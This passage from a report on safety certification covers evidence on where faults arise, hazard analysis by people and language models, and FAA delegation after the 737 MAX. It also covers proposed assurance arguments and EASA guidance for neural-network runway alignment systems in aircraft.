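Individual cases are poor evidence of how often each kind of fault occurs, so some researchers have classified large sets of faults. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors, 134 from the Voyager spacecraft and 253 from Galileo. The safety-related errors came most often from requirements that differed from what the spacecraft needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system. Very few were coding errors inside a single module. However, engineers found all 387 during integration and system testing, after programmers had tested each module separately.

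Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving industrial control systems, most of them small, in *Out of Control* (second edition, 2003). It assigned each to the stage at which its main cause arose:

| Stage | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
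| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 21% |

Specification is the largest group, but these figures are much less one-sided than Rushby's. "Design and implementation" includes choices of hardware as well as programming, so at most five incidents began with faulty code. A third of the incidents began after the system was in use. With only 34 incidents, chance could shift any of these shares by 10 percentage points or more.

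The NTSB's *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006) examined the certifier's role by reviewing four crashes. The crashes, none of which began with software, killed 715 people, about 60 per cent of the deaths on American airlines from 1994 to 2001, excluding the attacks of 11 September. In one, a jammed valve made the rudder move the wrong way. In the others, fuel vapour exploded in a tank, a worn screw thread in the tail gave way, and a tail fin broke off after a pilot pushed the rudder pedals back and forth.

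The NTSB considered the FAA's process sound, but criticised it for leaving some structural failures, such as the worn thread, and some interactions between people and machines, such as those involving the rudder pedals, out of safety assessments. It also found that the FAA did not adequately preserve the results of assessments or ensure that anyone kept checking their assumptions against experience in service. Twelve years later, the first MAX crashed after its certification had relied on an untested assumption about how pilots would react. The four crashes the NTSB studied are not a random sample, because it chose them for the questions they had raised about certification, but they show that the design claim can fail with no software involved.

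### What the accident record leaves out

Accidents reveal only the faults that remain after checking, so programming errors may rarely show up in accidents because the checks remove nearly all of them. Suppose developers make 200 mistakes in requirements and 800 in code. If the checks remove 90 per cent of the requirements mistakes and 99.9 per cent of the coding mistakes, 20 faulty requirements and about one coding fault remain. Investigators would then trace about 96 per cent of the remaining faults to requirements, although 80 per cent of the original mistakes were in code.

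A certifier who relaxed the checks on code because of that figure would be making a serious error. If the relaxed checks removed only 90 per cent of coding mistakes, 80 would remain, four times the number of faulty requirements. These numbers are invented, but the military transport software that German described had thousands of anomalies in its code. Much of that software had not yet completed verification, as Daniels objected, so it gives an idea of what code contains before the checks are finished. The Therac-25 is an example of what can happen when nobody does those checks properly.

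The record also omits failures that harm nobody. Ashmore and colleagues describe a military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted each time it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft coasted while they restarted, and the pilot did not notice. Dozens of these aircraft were in service by the time engineers discovered the problem, which they did only because a weapons test required them to record unusually detailed data.

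A design fault can remain hidden through millions of flights. In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei. The aircraft lost its automatic brakes, reverse thrust and the panels that help to slow it on the ground, and the crew stopped it about 30 feet from the end of the runway. The software had completed more than 8.7 million flights without this happening. Taiwanese investigators found that each computer's two internal channels had drifted slightly out of step, and that the pilot's pedal movements then made the channels' outputs differ by more than the permitted amount. Each computer then shut itself down, as it was designed to do when faulty.

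Manufacturers' internal records would be better evidence than accidents, because they cover faults caught at every stage. A certifier could use them to estimate how many coding mistakes each check removes and how many requirement mistakes pass every check. But as Rushby noted, the companies do not publish these records, and outsiders usually learn about a fault only when it causes an incident that requires investigation.

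## Experiments and field studies on analysts, reviewers and regulators

All the evidence described so far depends on the judgement of analysts, who decide what counts as a hazard, and of certifiers, who decide whether to believe them. Researchers have studied how well people make these judgements, though mostly on a small scale.

### How many hazards analysts find

For *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner taught fault trees, FMEA and STPA to 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three teams of seven analysed the software for a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each team used each method once, on a different system, and had two hours per analysis. The team then wrote a single list of software safety requirements.

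| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees but produced nearly twice as many requirements. Fault trees may have been at a disadvantage because each starts from one already identified accident.

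The paper calls the first measure recall, which usually means the share of everything there is to find. Here the total included only what the three teams reported, so a hazard that all of them missed did not affect the scores. The three averages also add up to exactly 100 per cent, which can happen only if no two teams reported the same requirement or if the researchers counted duplicates separately. The figures are therefore not a reliable measure of overlap. The scores give a trivial requirement the same weight as one that prevents a collision.

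The differences were statistically significant, but they come from nine reports by three teams. The students rated their own experience of safety analysis as low, so the experiment is a reasonable test of which method helps beginners most after a short course. It is weaker evidence about specialists, because much of what they contribute is knowledge that no method supplies, such as how smoke detectors behave in a cold hold.

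Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used more experienced analysts but only one for each method. They studied a car's collision-avoidance system, which warns the driver and then brakes automatically. One author had already analysed it with STPA. Another, with 20 years' industry experience, applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the earlier results.

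Together, the two analysts found 30 hazards. The paper reports that both found 13 of them, while nine came only from STPA and eight only from FMEA. However, its table matches those 13 FMEA entries to just 11 STPA hazards, which leaves 11 that only STPA found. On either count, the analysts had fewer than half of the hazards in common, and each working alone would have missed at least a quarter of them.

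The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. By that table, the FMEA analyst found 19 distinct hazards, and the STPA analyst found 11 of them, or 58 per cent. If the STPA analyst's 22 hazards were also 58 per cent of the total, there were about 38 hazards, including about eight that neither analyst found. This assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Some are probably hard for everyone to find, just as some inputs made several of Knight and Leveson's programs fail together, so the number missed is likely to be higher.

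Neither analyst found a hazard caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input. But a driver who brakes during automatic braking switches the system off for that collision, so braking too gently looks like an obvious candidate for a human error that could cause a hazard.

With one analyst per method, nobody can tell whether the differences came from the methods or the people. Two hospital teams in the same British NHS trust provide a better test, because both used FMEA on the same process, giving patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into five main steps, but according to AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety site, they did not reach similar conclusions about what could go wrong or how severe it would be.

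A related paper, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Neither team had included omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. The teams' scores for severity and probability also did not correlate significantly with the reports. Staff don't report every incident, so the reports are an imperfect standard for the scores, but they do show that the teams overlooked a common failure.

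A certifier who receives only the final scores from a risk assessment cannot see how much the analysts disagreed before settling on them. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. For half the failures, individual scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. The staff then met, agreed on final scores, dropped two failures and added four.

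These studies give a certifier better reason to require a second, independent analysis than to require a particular method. The certifier would also learn more from the two original lists than from a merged one.

### Language models as analysts

Carmakers grade each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Those ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on 3,000 such assessments collected from industrial projects. All the cases concern a car that produces unintended drive force, in varying traffic, weather and road conditions.

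The models nearly always identified the people at risk. They did much worse at explaining how the fault would lead to harm in the given situation, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. For integrity levels, the best accuracy was 53 per cent, and the best score was 0.26 out of 1 on a measure that counts rare levels as much as common ones.

When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the models wrongly put hazards that engineers had graded A, B or C into the QM class 41 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent without the written reasoning. A developer who accepted those ratings would have left out safety measures that the engineers considered necessary.

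Two engineers also reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90 per cent of the ratings and descriptions, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The reviewers had trained together on difficult examples and were checking assessments that other engineers had already written, so engineers writing their own assessments might agree less often.

An AI-written analysis can also look complete without being thorough. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that STPA analyses by models from five companies varied more than threefold in thoroughness. In a separate test, a model used STPA on the analysis tool itself and linked all 156 potentially unsafe commands to a hazard and a safety constraint. The paper acknowledges that this coverage was guaranteed, because a program had created a slot for every combination and derived the constraints from the entries. The model didn't mark any combination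 as not applicable, which may mean it filled in the slots without much thought.

*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in the analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own. Other results are more encouraging for AI as an assistant. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64 per cent of a model's responses contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed.

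Siddique's main concern is that an engineer who reads such a draft may adopt the AI's categories, spend most of the available time checking its entries and doubt any hazard it didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the work. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 60 per cent of the hazards, and the AI finds 40 per cent. If they work separately and their omissions are unrelated, together they find 76 per cent. If reading the draft beforehand halves the number the engineer finds, the combined total is 58 per cent, slightly less than the engineer would find alone.

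These percentages are invented, and Siddique offers a theory and reports no experiment on safety engineers. The closest evidence he cites is a study of 758 consultants, whose performance fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities. Still, the precaution he recommends takes little effort. The engineer completes an analysis before seeing the AI's, or works entirely separately from it.

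### How well reviewers judge an argument

There is little published evidence on whether two assessors given the same safety case would reach the same verdict, but more is known about why assessment is hard. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to find the argument in this material before they can judge it, and some end up commenting mainly on the presentation. Safety case writers also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

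Yu and colleagues describe a review procedure by the safety engineer Tim Kelly that is meant to prevent this by having reviewers work in a fixed order. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument, then check that its parts connect properly and that it is stated fully enough to be judged, and finally look for counter-arguments. Without the last step, a reviewer could approve a clear, well-organised argument for a false conclusion.

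Yu and colleagues turned review criteria like these into formal rules and used them to instruct four language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. Some reviews contained invented facts or comments too general to help the author, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine them. The researchers scored the reviews on whether they were coherent, useful and informative, so a review could score well and still miss the most important flaw.

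Some researchers propose assigning a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and calculating from these how confident the certifier should be in the conclusion. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such proposals. Supporters had usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, not an experiment or a comparison with past systems. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and showed that every method could give implausible results.

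Suppose the safety case for the cargo-fire system has ten parts, and a reviewer is 99 per cent confident in nine of them but only 10 per cent confident that the detectors work in the cold. Averaging gives 90 per cent, which hides a gap that could bring down the aeroplane. Multiplying gives 9 per cent, which seems more sensible. But multiplying also gives only 60 per cent when the reviewer is 95 per cent confident in each of the ten parts, and that figure falls further if the author splits the same argument into more detailed steps.

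A number can still be useful if it leads a reviewer to identify the weakest part. Graydon and Holloway object to relying on the calculated total to decide whether a system may enter service, at least until somebody shows that such totals predict anything.

### Nimrod and the dispute over safety cases

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a hot-air duct. The danger came partly from the original design and partly from later modifications, including the in-flight refuelling equipment.

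The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case with the Ministry of Defence, partly to find such fire risks. QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the work as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry.

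The authors assumed that the design handled every contingency, then collected documents to support that claim. The independent adviser did not prevent this. A second reader helps only if they look for hazards the authors missed or insist on answers to the questions the authors left open.

In 2011 Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to notice and believe that evidence more readily than evidence against it. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

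Defenders reply that every certification contains an argument, and that writing it down lets critics challenge it. Adler and Klaes (2022) make this point about assumptions in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. A standard written for simple machines may not suit a complex robot, and an assessor has no sign of the mismatch because the standard's reasoning is unstated. A written argument might state that an infrared camera detects workers only if their body heat is visible, which would lead an assessor to ask about insulated clothing.

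Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside consultants. Defenders of safety cases have since added formal ways to record objections, including the defeaters described earlier. These partly answer Leveson's criticisms, though defeater hacking remains possible.

Neither side can cite a controlled comparison of certification with and without safety cases. Leveson's criticism is strongest where the same people write the case, choose which objections to address and benefit from approval. A certifier could reduce this problem by having an independent team try to show that the system is unsafe, and requiring the applicant to publish that team's findings alongside its own argument.

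### Delegation to company engineers

Aviation certification depends heavily on people who work for the applicant. The sociologist John Downer examined the reasons in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), using official reports and correspondence with engineers. He explains that the FAA appoints company employees, typically with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check calculations, designs and tests on its behalf. The manufacturer usually nominates them and pays their salaries, while the FAA selects, trains and oversees them. Congress first authorised a version of this arrangement in the 1920s.

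The practice grew as aircraft became more complex. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of these representatives in the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 per cent, while FAA certification staff grew by 31 per cent. By 1992 there were 11 representatives per staff member, and more than 30 in some specialist areas. In 1993, congressional auditors estimated that the FAA was delegating 90 to 95 per cent of its certification activities.

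The main argument for delegation is that company engineers know the system best. Downer illustrates this with a test in which engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine. The rules set the speed at 200 knots, but critics wanted 250, because airliners may fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA replied that a slower bird can put more stress on the fan blades, because each blade then cuts off a larger slice. The pilots' union doubted this. Settling the question requires knowing how a particular blade bends and breaks, and the engineers who designed it are the most likely to know.

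The same problem arose on a larger scale with the flight management system of the Boeing 747-400. A 1989 internal review found that FAA staff had delegated practically all the certification work because they did not know the system well enough to contribute to the test requirements or check compliance. More staff would help, but Downer argues that even unlimited resources would not give outsiders the knowledge that comes from building the system.

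Supporters add that manufacturers have their own interest in making safe aircraft. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s gave the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 a bad reputation, airlines cancelled options to buy it, and the company eventually had to merge with Boeing. But self-interest does not remove the need for a certifier. As Downer points out, a company's future can also depend on getting a new aircraft approved on time, and an engineer who helped to build a system is not its most impartial judge.

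### Delegation after the 737 MAX

By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA had gone further and delegated authority to the company as an organisation. Boeing ran a unit of about 1,500 employees who could act for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. Boeing could choose the unit's members, who reported to Boeing managers.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which examined the 737 MAX's approval after the two crashes, concluded that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved. In this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

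A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives was more critical. It described cases in which Boeing's representatives knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Such fear could limit how much the FAA benefited from their knowledge of the aircraft.

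Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new member of a company's unit, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with unit members' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also validate assumptions about how people will respond to a critical design feature before it delegates findings on that feature. That requirement would have applied to Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS.

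The reform kept delegation and tightened supervision. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation against members less likely but had not ruled it out. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June 2025. That September, the agency again let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors.

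### Judging the makers instead of the machine

Downer argues that the FAA, which cannot verify most of an aircraft's details itself, delegates that work and instead judges whether the people doing it are competent and honest. It learns this through years of contact with engineers, including their gossip about whose work is careless. One regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence described some groups within a company as fit for safety-critical work and others as unfit to program a fruit machine.

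In 1998 the US National Research Council openly recommended something close to this when it advised the FAA to examine the qualifications and integrity of design organisations instead of trying to find problems in particular designs. Downer thinks the public seldom hears about the role of trust in certification because an official finding based on rules and measurements sounds more convincing than one based on trust.

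If that is how certification works, the approval process alone cannot explain aviation's safety record. In later work, including his 2024 book *Rational Accidents*, Downer attributes much of the record to stable designs and long service. Rushby also pointed to slow change and the lessons of accidents. In Downer's account, engineers can trust a new model largely because it resembles older aircraft that have flown in large numbers for decades and whose failures they already know. Nuclear reactors are fewer and more varied, so their builders have much less such experience to draw on.

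The 737 MAX supports part of this account, because earlier versions of the aircraft had been in service since the 1960s and the fatal hazard came from something new. But it also shows the danger of relying on the maker's reputation, since few companies had a longer record than Boeing. The Nimrod shows that long service can also mislead, because 30 years of flying had convinced people that the aircraft was safe when it still had a lethal fire hazard.

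The MAX also weakens the claim that outsiders cannot judge an aircraft's design. An FAA engineer who knew how MCAS worked would not have needed Boeing's inside knowledge to see the danger of relying on one sensor, but key certification staff did not know that MCAS's authority had been expanded. With better disclosure, the FAA could have done a useful technical review without duplicating Boeing's engineering organization.

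Some technical reviews have succeeded, such as those of the reactor shutdown software at Darlington and Sizewell B, where reviewers could compare the finished code with a written specification. Machine-checked proofs go further, because a certifier who trusts the proof checker does not have to trust the programmer who wrote the proof.

Downer's thesis therefore fits the design claim better than the implementation claim. A certifier can check code against its requirements without knowing whether the programmers were honest. Judging whether the requirements cover every contingency depends much more on what experienced people know and are willing to say.

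Insiders can also share a blind spot that outsiders have to point out. Downer describes outside campaigners who wanted smoke hoods, cabin sprinklers and backward-facing seats, because in many crashes people survive the impact and then die from fire or smoke. The FAA and the industry had mostly defined a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, so these measures were hard to argue for. Assessing the engineers' competence would not have revealed the gap, because competent engineers shared that definition.

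## Trial safety arguments for learned components in aircraft

Engineers can write requirements for a fire controller because they know what it should do with each set of voltages, but they can't do the same for a program that has to find the middle of a runway in a photograph. Although a person can see the answer in a particular picture, nobody can write a rule that turns thousands of brightness values into an aircraft's position. Developers therefore use a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A part whose behaviour comes from data in this way, and not from written requirements for each case, is called a learned component.

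### Training data as part of the specification

Each training example for a runway camera pairs an image with the aircraft's true distance d from the centreline and its true heading angle θ. The training procedure looks for weights that minimise the average, over all the images, of

(d′ − d)² + (θ′ − θ)²

where d′ and θ′ are the network's answers. A low average can hide dangerous errors. If two networks both get the heading right, one that is 3 metres out on every image scores the same as one that is exactly right on 99 images in 100 and 30 metres out on the other.

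In the notation of Gunter and colleagues, a program on its machine had to satisfy the specification (P, M ⊢ S). A learned component adds a step, because the trained network N now stands between the program and the specification:

P, M ⊢ N

N ⊢ S

W, S ⊢ R

Showing that the code reproduces the trained network (P, M ⊢ N) is ordinary implementation work. The code can pass that check and still steer an aircraft off the runway, because the network itself may be wrong. The specification S may require only that the network report the heading. The training images determine how the network handles rain, shadows or worn paint, so choosing them is partly design work.

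The fire controller's mistaken threshold of 2.5 volts was written down, so a reviewer could question it. If engineers had instead trained a network on data from smoke detectors in warm holds, the same mistake would be spread across all its weights, and the only visible sign of it would be the absence of cold holds from the data.

Two standard checks on code, tracing it to requirements and measuring structural coverage, lose most of their value for neural networks. According to slides from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, a single weight or line of code does not represent a design choice traceable to a requirement. Testers can also reach 100 per cent structural coverage too easily, because a network's code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image. Full coverage therefore does not reveal unintended behaviour or missing data.

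### A hypothetical Level A runway system

In July 2026 the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report it had sponsored from engineers at GE companies. The report builds safety arguments around the Overarching Properties of intent, correctness and innocuity. An earlier *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had called those properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, so the engineers had to work out what they require of a neural network. The GE team had previously tried its arguments on a Level D system and wanted a harder case. The report is research and does not set FAA policy.

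The imaginary system keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown, for example when the pilots are incapacitated. Cameras on the nose and each wing feed three separate perception units. Each unit contains an input filter, which should reject images unlike the training data, and a neural network that estimates d and θ. A flight management computer combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The system has two versions, with and without a pilot who can override it. Paul and colleagues assume that a failure of either version could be catastrophic, so the system is Level A.

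They used a public set of flight-simulator images from Stanford. A camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna took one picture a second as the aircraft moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. The Stanford researchers wanted a network small enough to analyse mathematically, so they cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted each picture to greyscale, divided it into 128 squares, and kept only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each square. This produced an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The network that processes it has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units and two outputs. If the 128 units are the pixels themselves, the network has about 2,300 adjustable parameters.

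There were 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images, divided almost equally among morning, afternoon, overcast and night. The researchers trained one network on each condition and a fifth on all four. The table gives each network's average squared error, with position and heading combined, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
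| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network's error rises from 3.3 to 68.9 at night, on the same runway and simulated aircraft. Tests on afternoon images alone would not have revealed this. The all-conditions network does much better, with errors of 2.7 to 3.7 by day and 15.7 at night. If the score is the sum of the two squared errors, a night score of 15.7 allows a typical position error of up to about 4 metres, compared with less than 2 metres by day.

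Paul and colleagues take the last row as a sign that the all-conditions network generalises across lighting conditions. I think this is too generous, because the network was trained on all four. Training on three conditions and testing on the fourth would be a fairer test. The single-condition networks did badly whenever they were trained on day conditions and tested on night ones, or the reverse.

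More night images might not solve the problem either. The night network was trained on 45,118 of them and still scored 21.6 at night, worse than the network trained on the same images plus the daytime ones. The tiny images taken after dark may contain too little information.

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) lists the conditions in which a self-taxiing aircraft must stay near the centreline, including night, rain, low visibility and crosswinds. The Stanford categories cover only lighting. They also come from one runway and one camera position, while the proposed system has cameras in three positions.

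### Failure conditions that need no fault

Paul and colleagues carried out a functional hazard assessment for the system and then extended it down to the network. They list six failure conditions as examples, not as a complete set, and class all six as catastrophic:

| Level | Failure condition | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
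| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The aircraft can no longer land safely |
| Perception units | Loss of correction data | None of the three units supplies a position and heading |
| Perception units | Misleading correction data | The units together give a dangerously wrong position or heading |
| Network | Robustness failure | Ordinary noise or distortion, missing from the training data, leads to a wrong answer |
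| Network | Out-of-distribution input | The images have changed, so the filter rejects them and the network gives no answer |

The last of these can occur when everything works as designed. Suppose a maintenance team installs a camera update that makes images slightly brighter. The filter correctly detects that the images differ from the training data and blocks them. If all three cameras receive the update, all three filters may block their images, leaving the aircraft without steering data during a landing.

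A network that handles continuously varying scenes will also sometimes give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has not seen before. Paul and colleagues consider this acceptable behaviour, not necessarily a failure of the network, because nobody expects perfect accuracy. But one wrong heading could lead to incorrect steering, so they count any network behaviour that could cause a higher-level failure condition as a failure condition, even if nothing has malfunctioned.

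To address robustness failures, a derived requirement states that the training data must include modified copies of images that exercise "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that could affect the output in foreseeable operating conditions. Developers might, for instance, tilt or blur each picture slightly. But the requirement covers only the training data, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the network will answer correctly, and the word "known" excludes variations nobody has thought of.

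The example requirements for the network's output are also incomplete. They require the angle between the aircraft and the runway but omit the distance from the centreline, which the steering needs too. They also don't set a maximum error, so a tester could not say whether a night score of 15.7 passes or fails.

### The three arguments, premise by premise

Each argument claims that the learned component, meaning the filter and network together, has one of the three properties. An applicant would have to support every premise with evidence. In outline, the premises are:

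| Property | What the applicant must show | In the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct and complete, and someone can verify them | They cover position as well as heading, with a maximum error for each |
| Intent | The development data suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples | There are images of wet runways, and every image has the right distance and angle attached |
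| Intent | Nobody uses the network outside its intended scope | The filter blocks images from a dirty lens |
| Correctness | The training process meets the conditions set for it | Developers trained the network on the approved images |
| Correctness | The qualification data, used for the final check, represent the operating conditions | The final check also includes wet runways |
| Correctness | The component meets its requirements on those data, both as trained and as installed | The network is accurate enough on the development computer and on the aircraft's computer |
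| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component | The assessment includes wrong answers to ordinary images |
| Innocuity | Requirements on the component or on the systems that use its output mitigate each one | The flight management computer detects disagreement among the three units |

The qualification data must be separate from the development data. Otherwise developers could tune the network to the qualification data, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it handles new images. Everything that prepares the images must work the same way during development, qualification and flight. The applicant would certify that part, like the rest of the conventional equipment, under existing standards or the Overarching Properties.

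Innocuity was the hardest property to argue. In conventional software, reviewers can look for code that no requirement calls for, such as the maintenance mode in the second-hand fire controller. Nobody can generally point to the part of a network that a requirement does not need. Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. Let F be all behaviours of the component that could have an unacceptable impact, I those that the safety assessment identifies, and M those that some requirement mitigates. The two innocuity premises are

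F ⊆ I and I ⊆ M

and together they give F ⊆ M, so no dangerous behaviour remains unmitigated. The logic is valid, but F ⊆ I is the old problem of listing every hazard. A footnote in the report concedes that it is hard to prove mathematically for systems operating in the real world.

The safety argument then depends heavily on having three cameras, because a unit cannot detect when its own answer to an ordinary image is wrong. The flight management computer must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This would catch three unrelated errors, but not the same error in all three networks. If the training data included no wet runways, reflections could mislead all three in the same way, much as several of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs. The rule would also miss a failure if two units agreed on a wrong answer and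 outvoted a correct one.

Announcing a failure is also of limited use without a pilot to respond. Paul and colleagues describe the redundancy as a simple example of a possible mitigation, so these objections apply more to the trial system than to the form of the argument. A real applicant could add an independent source of position data, such as satellite navigation or a radio beacon.

The report doesn't prescribe how to demonstrate any premise, and it supplies no body of evidence that would complete the arguments for this system. When the team chose among four possible systems, it gave "existing verification evidence" a weight of zero. The remaining questions are substantial:

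- how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter
- how to estimate a network's failure probability, as engineers do for sensors
- whether the arguments can include some explanation of how the network reaches its answers
- how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex environment
- how to detect a network's failures during operation

The missing failure probability matters a great deal at Level A. Even if the network had met an agreed error limit on all 26,396 test images, the 3/n rule would give 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than one image in 8,800. The rule also requires independent images, but many of these were taken a second apart and show nearly the same scene.

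### Learning assurance in Europe

EASA recognised early that certifiers would need to scrutinise a network's data as they do requirements. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed "learning assurance", which moves the focus of assurance to the data and the learning process. The main challenge, it said, was to guarantee that a network trained on a sample of data performs adequately on unseen data in operation.

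An applicant first states the operational domain, much as the developer of an automated vehicle does. For the runway system, the domain might cover particular runway types, light levels, amounts of rain and camera positions. The data must then be complete and representative. Roughly, complete data cover every relevant part of the domain, and representative data reflect the conditions the system will meet in service. The Stanford images cover all four of their lighting categories, but they would be incomplete for a domain that includes rain. If only one landing in twenty happened at night, a set with a quarter of its images from night would be unrepresentative.

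Generalisation is performance on data the network has not seen. One measure is the difference between the network's average error over the whole operational domain and its average error on the training data. Statistical theory can put an upper bound on this difference, but such bounds usually assume that the training data and the operational domain have the same mix of conditions. A bound calculated from afternoon images would not apply at night, when the error of the network trained on them is about twenty times higher.

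EASA organises this work as a W-shaped process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left to code at the bottom, and tests rising on the right to check each level. The W adds another descent and rise in the middle for the network:

1. Developers write requirements for the system, the learned component and the data.
2. They collect, label and check the data, then train the network.
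3. They verify the trained network on separate data.
4. They convert it into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer.
5. They verify the converted network and the complete system against the requirements.

Checking the network before and after conversion helps locate the source of a mistake. If the network fails before conversion, the cause is in the data, the training or the requirements. If it fails only afterwards, the conversion caused the failure, perhaps by rounding the weights too coarsely.

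The European texts were still changing at the end of 2026. EASA described Issue 02 of its concept paper, which contains the objectives for this process, as a first usable set and not yet definitive guidance. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA's responses were pending. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

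EASA (2026) released the third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. In early December, EASA still listed the paper on its website as "Proposed Issue 3". This issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

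### The unpublished industry standard and the FAA's approach

SAE and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for developing aircraft and air traffic systems with machine learning. As far as the available record shows, they have not published it. In August 2025, the slides in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December.

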